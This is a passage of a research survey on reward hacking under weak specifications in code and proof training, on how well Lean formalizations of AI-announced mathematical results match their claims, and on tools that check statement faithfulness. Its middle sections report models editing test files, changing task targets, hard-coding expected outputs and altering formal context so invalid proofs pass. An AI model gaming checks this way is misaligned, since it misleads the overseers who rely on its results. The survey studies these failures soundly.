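This rule catches only contracts that are recognizably trivial. *SpecRL* discourages less obvious weakness by awarding up to another 0.50 according to how many wrong outputs the contract rejects. It runs the program on chosen inputs and has a model replace the outputs with wrong ones. For a program that returns the largest item in a list, one test pairs the list [3,1,4,1,5] with the output 100. A contract that only requires the output to be at least as large as every item would accept 100.

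With the full reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote contracts that rejected 22.2% of the wrong outputs on average. The average was 19.1% when training left out the tests of whether contracts reject wrong outputs. Rewarding only verification encourages weak contracts. When training kept the tests but dropped the reward for verification, the average rose to 29.4%, but fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning began, as this reward encourages contracts that the program may not meet.

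A reference contract can also limit what a model learns. *SpecRL* trained comparison models with a reward that gave full credit to any contract provably at least as strong as the dataset's. In one example, a method that searches for an item by name, the dataset's contract rejected only two of eight wrong outputs. The comparison model's contract rejected five and already earned full credit, so a stronger contract would have earned no more reward. The model trained on the graded tests produced a contract that rejected all eight. But these tests compare contracts with the existing program, so a contract that accurately describes a bug could still earn full reward.

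### Inflated pass rates in proof training

Developers can miss this kind of gap even when they check that the theorem has not changed. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. Around step 80, the share of proofs that passed jumped. The reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to match the original, but the model had learned to edit the formal context around the theorem in ways that made invalid proofs pass.

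The developers added a stricter check of the whole file and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the models from the faulty and repaired runs on 1,024 training problems.

| Model | Passed the earlier checks | Also passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| faulty reward, step 100 | 97.6% | 27.9% |
| repaired reward, step 96 | 68.6% | 48.7% |

As in the 1,000-task example, the model with the higher apparent score had fewer valid solutions. The 21-point gap between the valid rates suggests that invalid proofs had replaced valid ones rather than just adding to them. However, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* gives no matching figures for step 80, so it is unclear whether the faulty run lost ability or failed to gain it.

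The repair did not remove the habit completely. Of the repaired model's proofs that passed the earlier checks, 29% still failed the stricter one. Training had resumed at about the point where the surge began, so the model may already have been producing such proofs.

### Whether the habit reaches sound tasks

A trivial answer gets no reward on a sound task, so training should discourage it there. A model that can recognize a weak specification could learn to exploit only the tasks that have one. The evidence on whether habits learned on weak tasks stay confined to them is mixed, and most of it comes from experiments with tests or simple answer checkers, not rewritten contracts.

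*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a clean comparison. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python tasks, with five runs of each. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task. The copy with the weaker original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new tasks, graded by the larger set, it did only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse.

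The weak tests did reward wrong programs. On tasks with known gaps in their tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. According to Zhang's audit, some of the extra tests were faulty, and only about half of these failing programs were actually wrong. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have rewarded the model's existing errors without teaching it to make more of them.

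This is good evidence that not every weak checker does lasting damage, but it may be weak evidence about trivial answers. The wrong programs were serious attempts with bugs, and the bugs differed from task to task, so there was no single trick to learn. Returning 0, by contrast, could satisfy many weak contracts. Training was also short, and both copies improved by less than three points on new tasks from the same collection, so they had little opportunity to learn any habit.

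A trick that works on every problem can do much more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they began writing code and making up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

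The size of the checker's error did not predict how much it harmed training. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. Halving this range to cover only answers on one side made the results worse, even though the checker accepted fewer wrong answers. Random errors do less harm and, according to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), mostly slow training down, as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The errors caused by a weak specification are not random, because it accepts the same wrong answer every time.

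Egashira and colleagues also alternated the faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker on every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent the early plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct working. A dataset of mostly sound tasks might protect a model in a similar way, although mixing sound tasks with weak ones is not quite the same as applying a correct checker to every task.

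*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a habit can spread. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model received one file with the problem and another with the test, and could edit both. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. One of these, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rewrote the task in about 60% of its attempts by changing the target to match an expression it could already compute.

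Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept every example that passed the test, including the 1.2% in which the stronger model had cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of the problems. Other models were less susceptible, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems without cheating.

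They next tested models on HumanEval, showing them up to three tests per task. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, a judging model labelled 3% as cheating for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% after all the training. The trained model had cheated on the arithmetic task by overriding the test, but on HumanEval it wrote the expected values into the program, so it had apparently learned something more general than one way of cheating. Penalizing cheating during the arithmetic training reduced the 38% to as little as 15%, which suggests that the faulty reward caused much of the increase.

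However, a HumanEval task with three visible tests is weakly checked, so this shows the model carrying a habit from one exploitable task to another. It doesn't show that the model would hard-code answers when it had reason to expect a thorough check. Editing a test file is also more blatant than meeting a weak contract exactly as written, and a model might generalize differently from the two.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to exploit coding rewards also raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. This result has a similar limitation, because the model's role in the experiment was to find exploits. An ordinary model that encounters a few weak tasks might not change as much.

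Tests of released models hint that such habits survive outside the training tasks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) asked models to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from examples. GPT-5 and Olmo3, which had been trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, sometimes listed the answer for each train instead of giving a rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not been trained this way, did not take this shortcut. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot identify the cause. In controlled training, however, the shortcut emerged when the checker only compared the answers for the given trains. Also checking the output on an isomorphic version of the problem, where a list of answers fails, eliminated the shortcut.

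## Formal statements behind AI proofs of research mathematics

In 2026, AI companies announced several major results in mathematics and said that Lean had checked the proofs. If Lean accepts a file with no `sorry` and no added axioms, the theorem stated in that file is proved. But Lean does not check whether the file states the announced theorem or whether the argument in the accompanying paper is correct, and readers of the announcement need to know both.

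A reader who wants to know what has been proved has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, but can skip the formal proof. Using Lean as evidence for a written argument requires comparing that argument with the formal proof step by step.

### Reading the statement

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such announcements, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In outline:

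```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

A Lean statement that no natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, but no proof of it would compile.

The mistake does little harm if the task is to prove the statement, since nobody will succeed. It is more dangerous if the task accepts either a proof or a disproof, because zero then gives an immediate but worthless disproof.

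Anyone who knows Lean and mathematics would notice the problem in two lines of code. A statement that depends on thousands of lines of definitions is much harder to check. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code because mathlib lacked some of the necessary concepts.

The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

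According to the Xena Project, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against only some errors. If the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, a definition that described the wrong group would leave a real one off and make the theorem false. A definition loose enough to cover extra groups would make the theorem weaker but still provable.

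### Lean code for OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to a Xena Project post, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and offered the code only as an accompaniment to the papers. The post's author suspects that some of the formalizations were unfinished when OpenAI published.

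Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The post calls the Lean proof of this corollary an impressive achievement, but the full conjecture depends on the written argument. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the full conjecture had been proved in Lean.

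The post gives two figures for how many papers have Lean code. It first says "around 45%", which would be about 325 of the 722 papers, and later refers to 290 theorems with code, which is 40%. The post counts the 38 cases where the code omits the main theorem among the 290. Adding them to the 290 instead would give 328, or 45.4%, which matches the first figure, but this may be a coincidence. On either count, the code omits the main theorem in roughly one case in eight.

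For many of the other papers, nobody had systematically compared the statements by mid-November, although the post's author had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

### Erdős problem 124

Sometimes the formal statement matches its source, but the source exists in more than one version. In late November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 from the website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's forum whether the proof was a big deal.

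The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone should first confirm the Lean statement, because Google DeepMind's version seemed to have an issue. Buzzard had not read it carefully, and nobody in the discussion later identified a fault.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, answered a few hours later that the Lean statement correctly expressed a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked a harder version in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, and an easier one in two little-known problem collections in 1997. Aristotle proved the easier version, and its proof appears to have no bearing on the harder one. The gap therefore came from Erdős's own texts, not from the translation into Lean.

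Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly. However, the 1996 paper does not mention the short solution to the easier version, and Bloom took this omission as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. In that case, Erdős may have meant what he wrote. If he made a mistake, the Lean statement matches the printed question but is weaker than the one he intended, and comparing the Lean with the text would not reveal this.

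The version also affects how impressive the result is. Bloom judged the solution comparable to those of competition problems, and pointed out that a problem can stay open for 30 years because nobody has seriously tried it. Bloom had posted this one on the website and had not pursued it further.

### Expert review in FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom later helped build a benchmark in which an expert chooses between versions before any model starts work. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

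An earlier experiment shows why the choice matters. A team ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's library of open problems in Lean. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved. In a fifth, about the density of a set, the agent disproved the claim under one definition of density and proved it under a second, and the claim remains open under a third. For the other two, the agent resolved only some of the parts or a variant.

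For the new benchmark, Bloom picked one question from each problem that contained several, choosing the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. It did not fit the format because its answer is a number. That number is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has three conjectures, one for each value.

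Fifty of the 68 statements came from Formal Conjectures. An automatic pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation for faithfulness. Comparator checks each submitted proof against these statements.

An expert can review 18 statements closely, especially when they are short. A problem was eligible only if mathlib's definitions, or brief additions to them, could express it, which excluded problems like the Hodge conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom report an individual review only for the 18 new translations. For the other 50, Bloom chose between versions when the library had several, but the translations depend mostly on the library's contributors.

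Errors in these statements could produce false successes, because a model can earn credit for disproving one. At least one of the published disproofs is clearly substantial, since it answers the question Erdős asked and does not depend on a special case such as zero. Problem 1 concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which different subsets always have different sums, such as the powers of two 1, 2, 4, ..., 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

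The web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026. The 17 include solutions from outside the benchmark, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

### An outside force in the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching unlimited speeds in a finite time. Its official problem has four versions. A and B require a proof that smooth solutions always exist. C and D require a proof that they can fail to exist, and allow an outside force to act on the fluid.

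*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announces a proof of versions C and D of the official problem, with a Lean formalization. The formal theorems, as described in the documentation for OpenAI's code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, match both the announcement and the official problem. They state that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting state and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. In C, which concerns unbounded space, a solution counts only if its energy also stays bounded.

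OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem drew the complaint that it solved the wrong problem. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that most experts think of the problem without an outside force, while OpenAI's solution depends on a highly contrived one. Three mathematicians proved that the solution's method cannot work without the force. In September 2026, Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considered the Clay problem settled but the main question about the equations still open.

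The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official text in 2000, and it explicitly offers the version with a force, although Howlett describes the model as having found and exploited a loophole in the question. OpenAI says its staff assigned C and D to some groups of agents and A and B to others, so the agents did not have to discover the option themselves. As with Erdős problem 124, the disputed choice was already in a human-written text, and a faithful translation into Lean would preserve it.

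### Two Navier–Stokes proofs

OpenAI's agents found the argument after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The company also published a 166-page written proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

They do not dispute the final theorem and explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is right. They allege a mismatch between intermediate results in the paper and the closest results they could find in the code.

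One of these is Lemma 8.6. Let N be the operation of taking the derivative of a periodic function of two variables in a certain fixed direction, so that N⁻¹F is a function whose derivative in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. If ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size reached by F and its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

- paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
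- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here C and K may depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F.

The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because it uses a general lemma that requires faster decay. Both proofs split F into waves with frequencies k. Undoing the derivative can multiply a wave by up to about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so after both steps they still shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³. This is enough to make their sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies finite, but the lemma requires 1/|k|⁴.

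The paper's four-derivative calculation looks correct, so this mismatch does not indicate an error. The theorem still holds with the weaker estimate, because F is smooth and has derivatives of every order, so the Lean proof can use five.

Bastounis and colleagues' other main example, equation 10.19, is part of an argument that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using one measure of how far the solutions differ. The Lean version also uses the gradient of that difference, and the two bounds are hard to compare. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about them and compensates with an extra derivative.

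These differences don't affect whether the fluid can blow up under a force, but they matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate, because Lean has not checked that version. OpenAI says the code formalizes "the results presented in" its papers, which is accurate for the main theorems but not for every lemma.

A simpler experiment by Bastounis and colleagues shows how a written proof could be wrong even though Lean accepted what was meant to be its translation. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which fails at x = 0, where it gives −1 instead of 1. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Cornish and colleagues measured the same kind of silent correction in translations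 of single steps. When the only requirement is a proof that compiles, repairing the argument counts as a success, even if the reader wanted to know whether the original was sound.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the written proof is technically correct, although one described the paper as "not written for humans". If they believe this mainly because of the Lean check, Bastounis and colleagues' objection applies.

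### How Lean proves Fermat's Last Theorem

A similar question applies to Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved. The formal proof is 13 million lines of code. The Xena Project post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only after Anthropic gave them access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared parts of the code with the papers behind the classical proof. The final statement matches the theorem. It requires the three numbers to be positive, which rules out trivial solutions that use zero, and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

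The code also follows the classical strategy. It assumes that a counterexample exists and uses it to build an elliptic curve called a Frey curve. It then proves that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. From this it derives another modular form with properties that no nonzero form can have, so the counterexample cannot exist.

Some of the steps differ from the published ones. A standard survey defines a modular curve by several equivalent geometric properties, such as having a suitable map onto it from another known curve. The Lean definition requires only a modular form whose coefficients match numbers calculated from the curve at all but finitely many primes. This is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but recovering the geometric map would require another theorem connecting the two definitions, and Asher did not find one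 in the code.

Other results are stated only for Frey curves, whereas the published versions are more general. A Frey curve is built from a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Since the theorem is true, no such curves exist, and any statement about all of them is vacuously true. These results are still legitimate steps in a proof by contradiction, but they don't apply to any actual curve, which limits their use elsewhere.

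None of the differences that Asher investigated revealed an error in the papers or the code. The audit covered only selected results. AI agents made the comparisons, with a second agent challenging the first one's report, and they may have missed a connection somewhere in the 13 million lines. Even so, the comparison gives a good idea of what to check before using an intermediate theorem for another purpose.

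### A limit on faithful translation

A project that translates whole books has to get every definition and theorem right, since readers will want to use all of them. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. It had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other models. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and could not find one without a fatal error. These are individual forum comments, not a systematic audit, but they describe errors in the statements themselves, which are more serious than a lemma that needs an extra derivative.

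Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no translator can get every case right. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) with whole-number coefficients and defines M as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, ..., xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(M + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If M exists, the remark is school algebra. If the equation has a solution for every n, neither M nor r exists, and they argue that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

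Lean's acceptance does not distinguish these cases. The polynomial p = x₁ + x₂ − n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n. The obvious Lean function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, just as natural-number subtraction returns 0 for 3 − 5. The code then sets M = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity for a number that the textbook's definition leaves undefined.

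Under the theorem, when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every such polynomial whether M exists. This remains true even if the algorithm can use an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, a task known as the halting problem that no ordinary algorithm can solve. With that device, the algorithm could test any single n by checking whether a search for solutions would ever stop, but if M does not exist, it would have to test infinitely many values of n.

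To prove this, Bastounis and colleagues use work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which shows that a polynomial equation in nine unknowns can represent whether a program stops on a given input. Whether M exists then depends on whether a program runs forever on at least one input, a question logicians already knew the device could not answer. They make the question even harder by adding more alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of M. No fixed number of layers covers all the cases, which is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

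The result is less discouraging than that phrase suggests, because it applies only to a translator that must always either translate faithfully or correctly declare that no faithful translation exists. It does not rule out a translator that can answer "I don't know", or one that states the existence of M as an explicit assumption, as with the nonempty set in the extreme value theorem, although this adds a condition that the textbook left out. Human translators would struggle with the same polynomials, and a careful author would prove that M exists before using it. The theorem also does not show how often real papers contain such definitions.

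It concerns only ambiguity about whether a definition refers to anything. Both versions of Erdős problem 124 are well defined, but it is hard to know which one Erdős had in mind in 1997, and being able to answer every mathematical question would not settle that.

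## How to check that a rewrite kept the meaning

No algorithm can recognize every rewrite that keeps the meaning, but most changes in meaning are ordinary mistakes, such as a dropped condition, a wrong index or an added assumption. The available checks differ mainly in what they compare the rewrite with.

| Check | What it needs besides the rewrite | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
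| back-translation | the original text | any difference that survives into English | contradictions, and anything the models overlook |
| vacuity check | nothing, or a finished proof | contradictory assumptions | a theorem with real content but the wrong meaning |
| counterexample search | nothing | false statements | true statements with the wrong meaning |
| equivalence proof | a trusted formal version | drift in either direction | errors in the trusted version |
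| tests of a contract | answers known to be right or wrong | drift in either direction | any case without a test |
| conflict proof | the tests that will grade the task | tests that reject what the text asks for | tests that are too lenient |

### Back-translation

The simplest check is to show a model the requirement and the contract together and ask whether they agree. Amster and colleagues argue that this biases the answer, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is more likely to interpret the contract as describing sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, uses two models. The first receives only the contract or theorem, plus any definitions needed to read it, and describes the guarantee in English. The second receives that description and the requirement, but not the contract, and checks whether they express the same guarantee.

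In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the result as `c`. The contract was:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The slice on the left leaves out the last element, so this contract specifies removal from the wrong end. The first model, which was not given the requirement, described the output as all the elements except the last. The second model compared this with "removes the front element" and reported the mismatch.

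The benchmark for claimcheck has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text: 362 Dafny contracts, 1,296 theorems in Lean, 920 in Isabelle (another proof assistant) and 656 in Rocq. The theorems come from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. The unfaithful pairs are faithful ones with deliberate errors added, such as a negated theorem or a changed number.

A judge could score well on a set like this just by noticing which texts look edited, so Amster and colleagues added harmless edits, which make up 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs. For example, the correct contract for a method that swaps two integers has two guarantees, and the harmless edit joins them with "and". One damaged version covers only the case where the first integer is 0, and another guarantees that both integers stay unchanged. For each harmless edit in Dafny and Lean, a machine-checked proof shows that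 the edited text is equivalent to the original. In Isabelle and Rocq, the edits follow logical rules that hold for any statement, such as adding a double negation.

Macro recall is the average of the share of faithful pairs that a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs that it rejects. On Dafny, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the faithful pairs and rejected 94.5% of the unfaithful ones, for a macro recall of 93.1%. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%, regardless of what proportion of the pairs are faithful.

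| Macro recall, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| single call with a list of harmless edits and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because claimcheck's judge has the same list. Hiding the requirement from the first model also helped. When that model could see the requirement, the share of damaged texts that claimcheck rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, which is consistent with the model's descriptions starting to echo the requirement.

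Most of claimcheck's advantage comes from accepting faithful texts. On Lean, it caught 88.4% of damaged theorems, compared with 95.9% for the single call with the list. Someone filtering tasks for training might prefer the single call there, since discarding a good statement usually does less harm than keeping a bad one.

The advantage also shrinks with stronger judges. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, claimcheck scored up to 27.5 points higher than a plain single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 92.2 and 95.6 in a single call with the list, and claimcheck changed this by less than a point in every language. These runs used the version in which the judge also sees the formal text, so the blind version might have done slightly better.

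The benchmark is probably easier than real use, because negated theorems, which are easy to spot, make up 92% of the damaged Isabelle texts and 83% of the Rocq ones. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled. In that comparison, the direct judge scored 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and back-translation scored 0.65.

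More elaborate checks also cost more. *Fyan* (2026) describes an audit that extracts the content of the source and of the Lean statement, then aligns the two. The audit cost about 0.15 yuan per statement, roughly 20 times as much as a single judgment, and wrongly flagged 39 of 150 faithful statements.

### Vacuity checks and formula 7.13.5

Suppose a theorem assumes n < 3 and 5 < n, and concludes n = 7. A proof that derives a contradiction from these assumptions would also work for any other conclusion. A vacuity check therefore replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary proposition, about which nothing is known, and tests whether the same proof still compiles.

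Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, used this check while translating part of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, into Lean. Formula 7.13.5 approximates the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), the complex numbers x + iy where C equals 0. It covers the zeros with x and y both positive, which the library lists in order of increasing distance from 0. The Lean version instead assumed a sequence that contains all of these zeros in order of increasing x.

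No such sequence exists. The zeros in the library's list get arbitrarily close to the horizontal axis. The function also has a mirror symmetry, so if x + iy is a zero, y + ix is too. There are therefore zeros with arbitrarily small x, and a list in order of increasing x can't have a first member.

A direct judge and a back-translation check both rated this statement faithful, every other method in the comparison accepted it, and its proof compiled. Only the vacuity check flagged it, but this was not an independent test, because Mei and Douglas built that check after a review of the proof had found the contradiction. The English comparison could also have caught part of the problem, since "increasing real part" and "increasing absolute value" are visibly different.

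To repair the statement, the translator had to order the zeros by distance and also notice that "all zeros" was wrong. The two zeros in a mirror pair are equally far from 0, and the formula fits only the one near the horizontal axis. The library's list evidently includes one zero from each pair.

This check needs a finished proof, and it finds a contradiction only if the proof relies on it. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does not need the original proof. The tool replaces the conclusion with "false" and has automatic provers try to derive that from the assumptions. The provers have to find the contradiction themselves, which is easy for n < 3 and 5 < n but would be much harder for the Fresnel zeros.

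Neither check would catch a rewrite of the extreme value theorem that also assumes the function is increasing. The rewritten theorem is weaker than the original, but it isn't vacuous, because increasing functions exist.

### Dropping assumptions and trying numbers

ProofPatch can also test for unnecessary assumptions. In one example, a function called `clamp` moves a number x into the range from `lo` to `hi`. One theorem assumes lo ≤ hi and concludes that the result never exceeds hi. When the reviewer drops the assumption, random testing finds a counterexample (with lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, the function returns 1), so the assumption is needed. A second theorem makes the same assumption and concludes that the result is never below lo. Its proof still works without the assumption, and the English version does not mention one, so the reviewer rejects the formal statement as too weak.

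On 1,527 labelled statements, between 88% and 96% of the tool's flags were correct. A flag is therefore good evidence of an error, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that a statement was translated correctly, because a mistranslation can produce a true theorem that looks normal until someone compares it with the English.

Mei and Douglas also evaluate both sides of a formula at sample points. According to one textbook statement, a single constant C bounds a certain error for every function that is complex-differentiable near the unit disk and nonzero at 0. For the function eᶻ, one case of this claim is |z| ≤ C|z|². Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no constant satisfies as z approaches 0. The judges that accepted the Lean translation as faithful were correct, but the textbook statement was false.

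In that collection, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and expert review found a defect in every one. In 37 of them, the source had a defect, and sometimes the translation did too. Under the strict definition of drift, a faithful copy of a false statement has not drifted, but it is still unsuitable for training a prover.

The check also can't evaluate limits or infinite sums. Because it samples points from the domain in the Lean statement, it won't detect whether that domain is smaller than the original one, and it may miss a few isolated points where the formula fails.

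Mei and Douglas rejected a statement if any of their checks flagged it. On 471 statements from their own project, 4.8% of the accepted statements were wrong, compared with 15.7% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. The combined checks also flagged more of the correct statements, 45.1% compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5. This strictness does not explain the whole improvement, because LeanScorer, which has a model grade a statement part by part, flagged even more of the correct statements (54.4%), yet 10.8% of those it accepted were wrong.

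### Comparing a rewrite with a trusted version

If a trusted formal version already exists, a prover can try to show that the rewrite and the trusted version imply each other. The rewrite is not too weak if it implies the trusted version, and not too strong if the trusted version implies it.

Any two true theorems imply each other, since a prover can ignore the first and prove the second from scratch. A test that only checks for mutual implication would therefore count 2 + 2 = 4 as equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. To avoid this, a method called BEq requires each proof to use the statement it starts from.

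*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) applied BEq to 183 pairs of Lean translations. In each pair, an expert had approved one translation of a textbook statement, and two judging models had accepted the other as a translation of the same statement. BEq certified 113 pairs as equivalent. It succeeded on all 46 pairs with essentially the same Lean code but on only 67 of the 137 pairs with different code. The remaining 70 pairs are unresolved, because the prover's failure to find a proof doesn't mean the statements differ.

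*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) compares the errors that compilers and judges catch. DeepSeek V4-Pro translated 186 undergraduate problems into Lean, and Claude Opus 4.7 compared each translation with a trusted version. If a translation did not compile, Opus judged whether it would be equivalent with its Lean errors fixed.

| | Opus: equivalent | Opus: not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
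| compiles | 95 | 16 |
| does not compile | 61 | 14 |

The compiler caught 75 of the 91 failures and Opus caught 30. Both caught the same failure in only 14 cases, so neither check could replace the other. The 61 failures that only the compiler caught were correct mathematics written in invalid Lean. The 16 that only Opus caught are the dangerous ones, because they would have entered a dataset undetected with only the compiler as a check.

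When DeepSeek could revise its translations up to three times using Lean's error messages, the number that compiled and had the right meaning rose from 95 to 131. The number that compiled with the wrong meaning fell only from 16 to 10. Revision corrected 14 of the original 16, but eight new errors appeared.

Zhang and colleagues found a worse trade-off with an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could keep revising for much longer. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but the share that also satisfied the judges rose by only 27 points. In runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably took more steps, but a high step count is still a useful warning sign.

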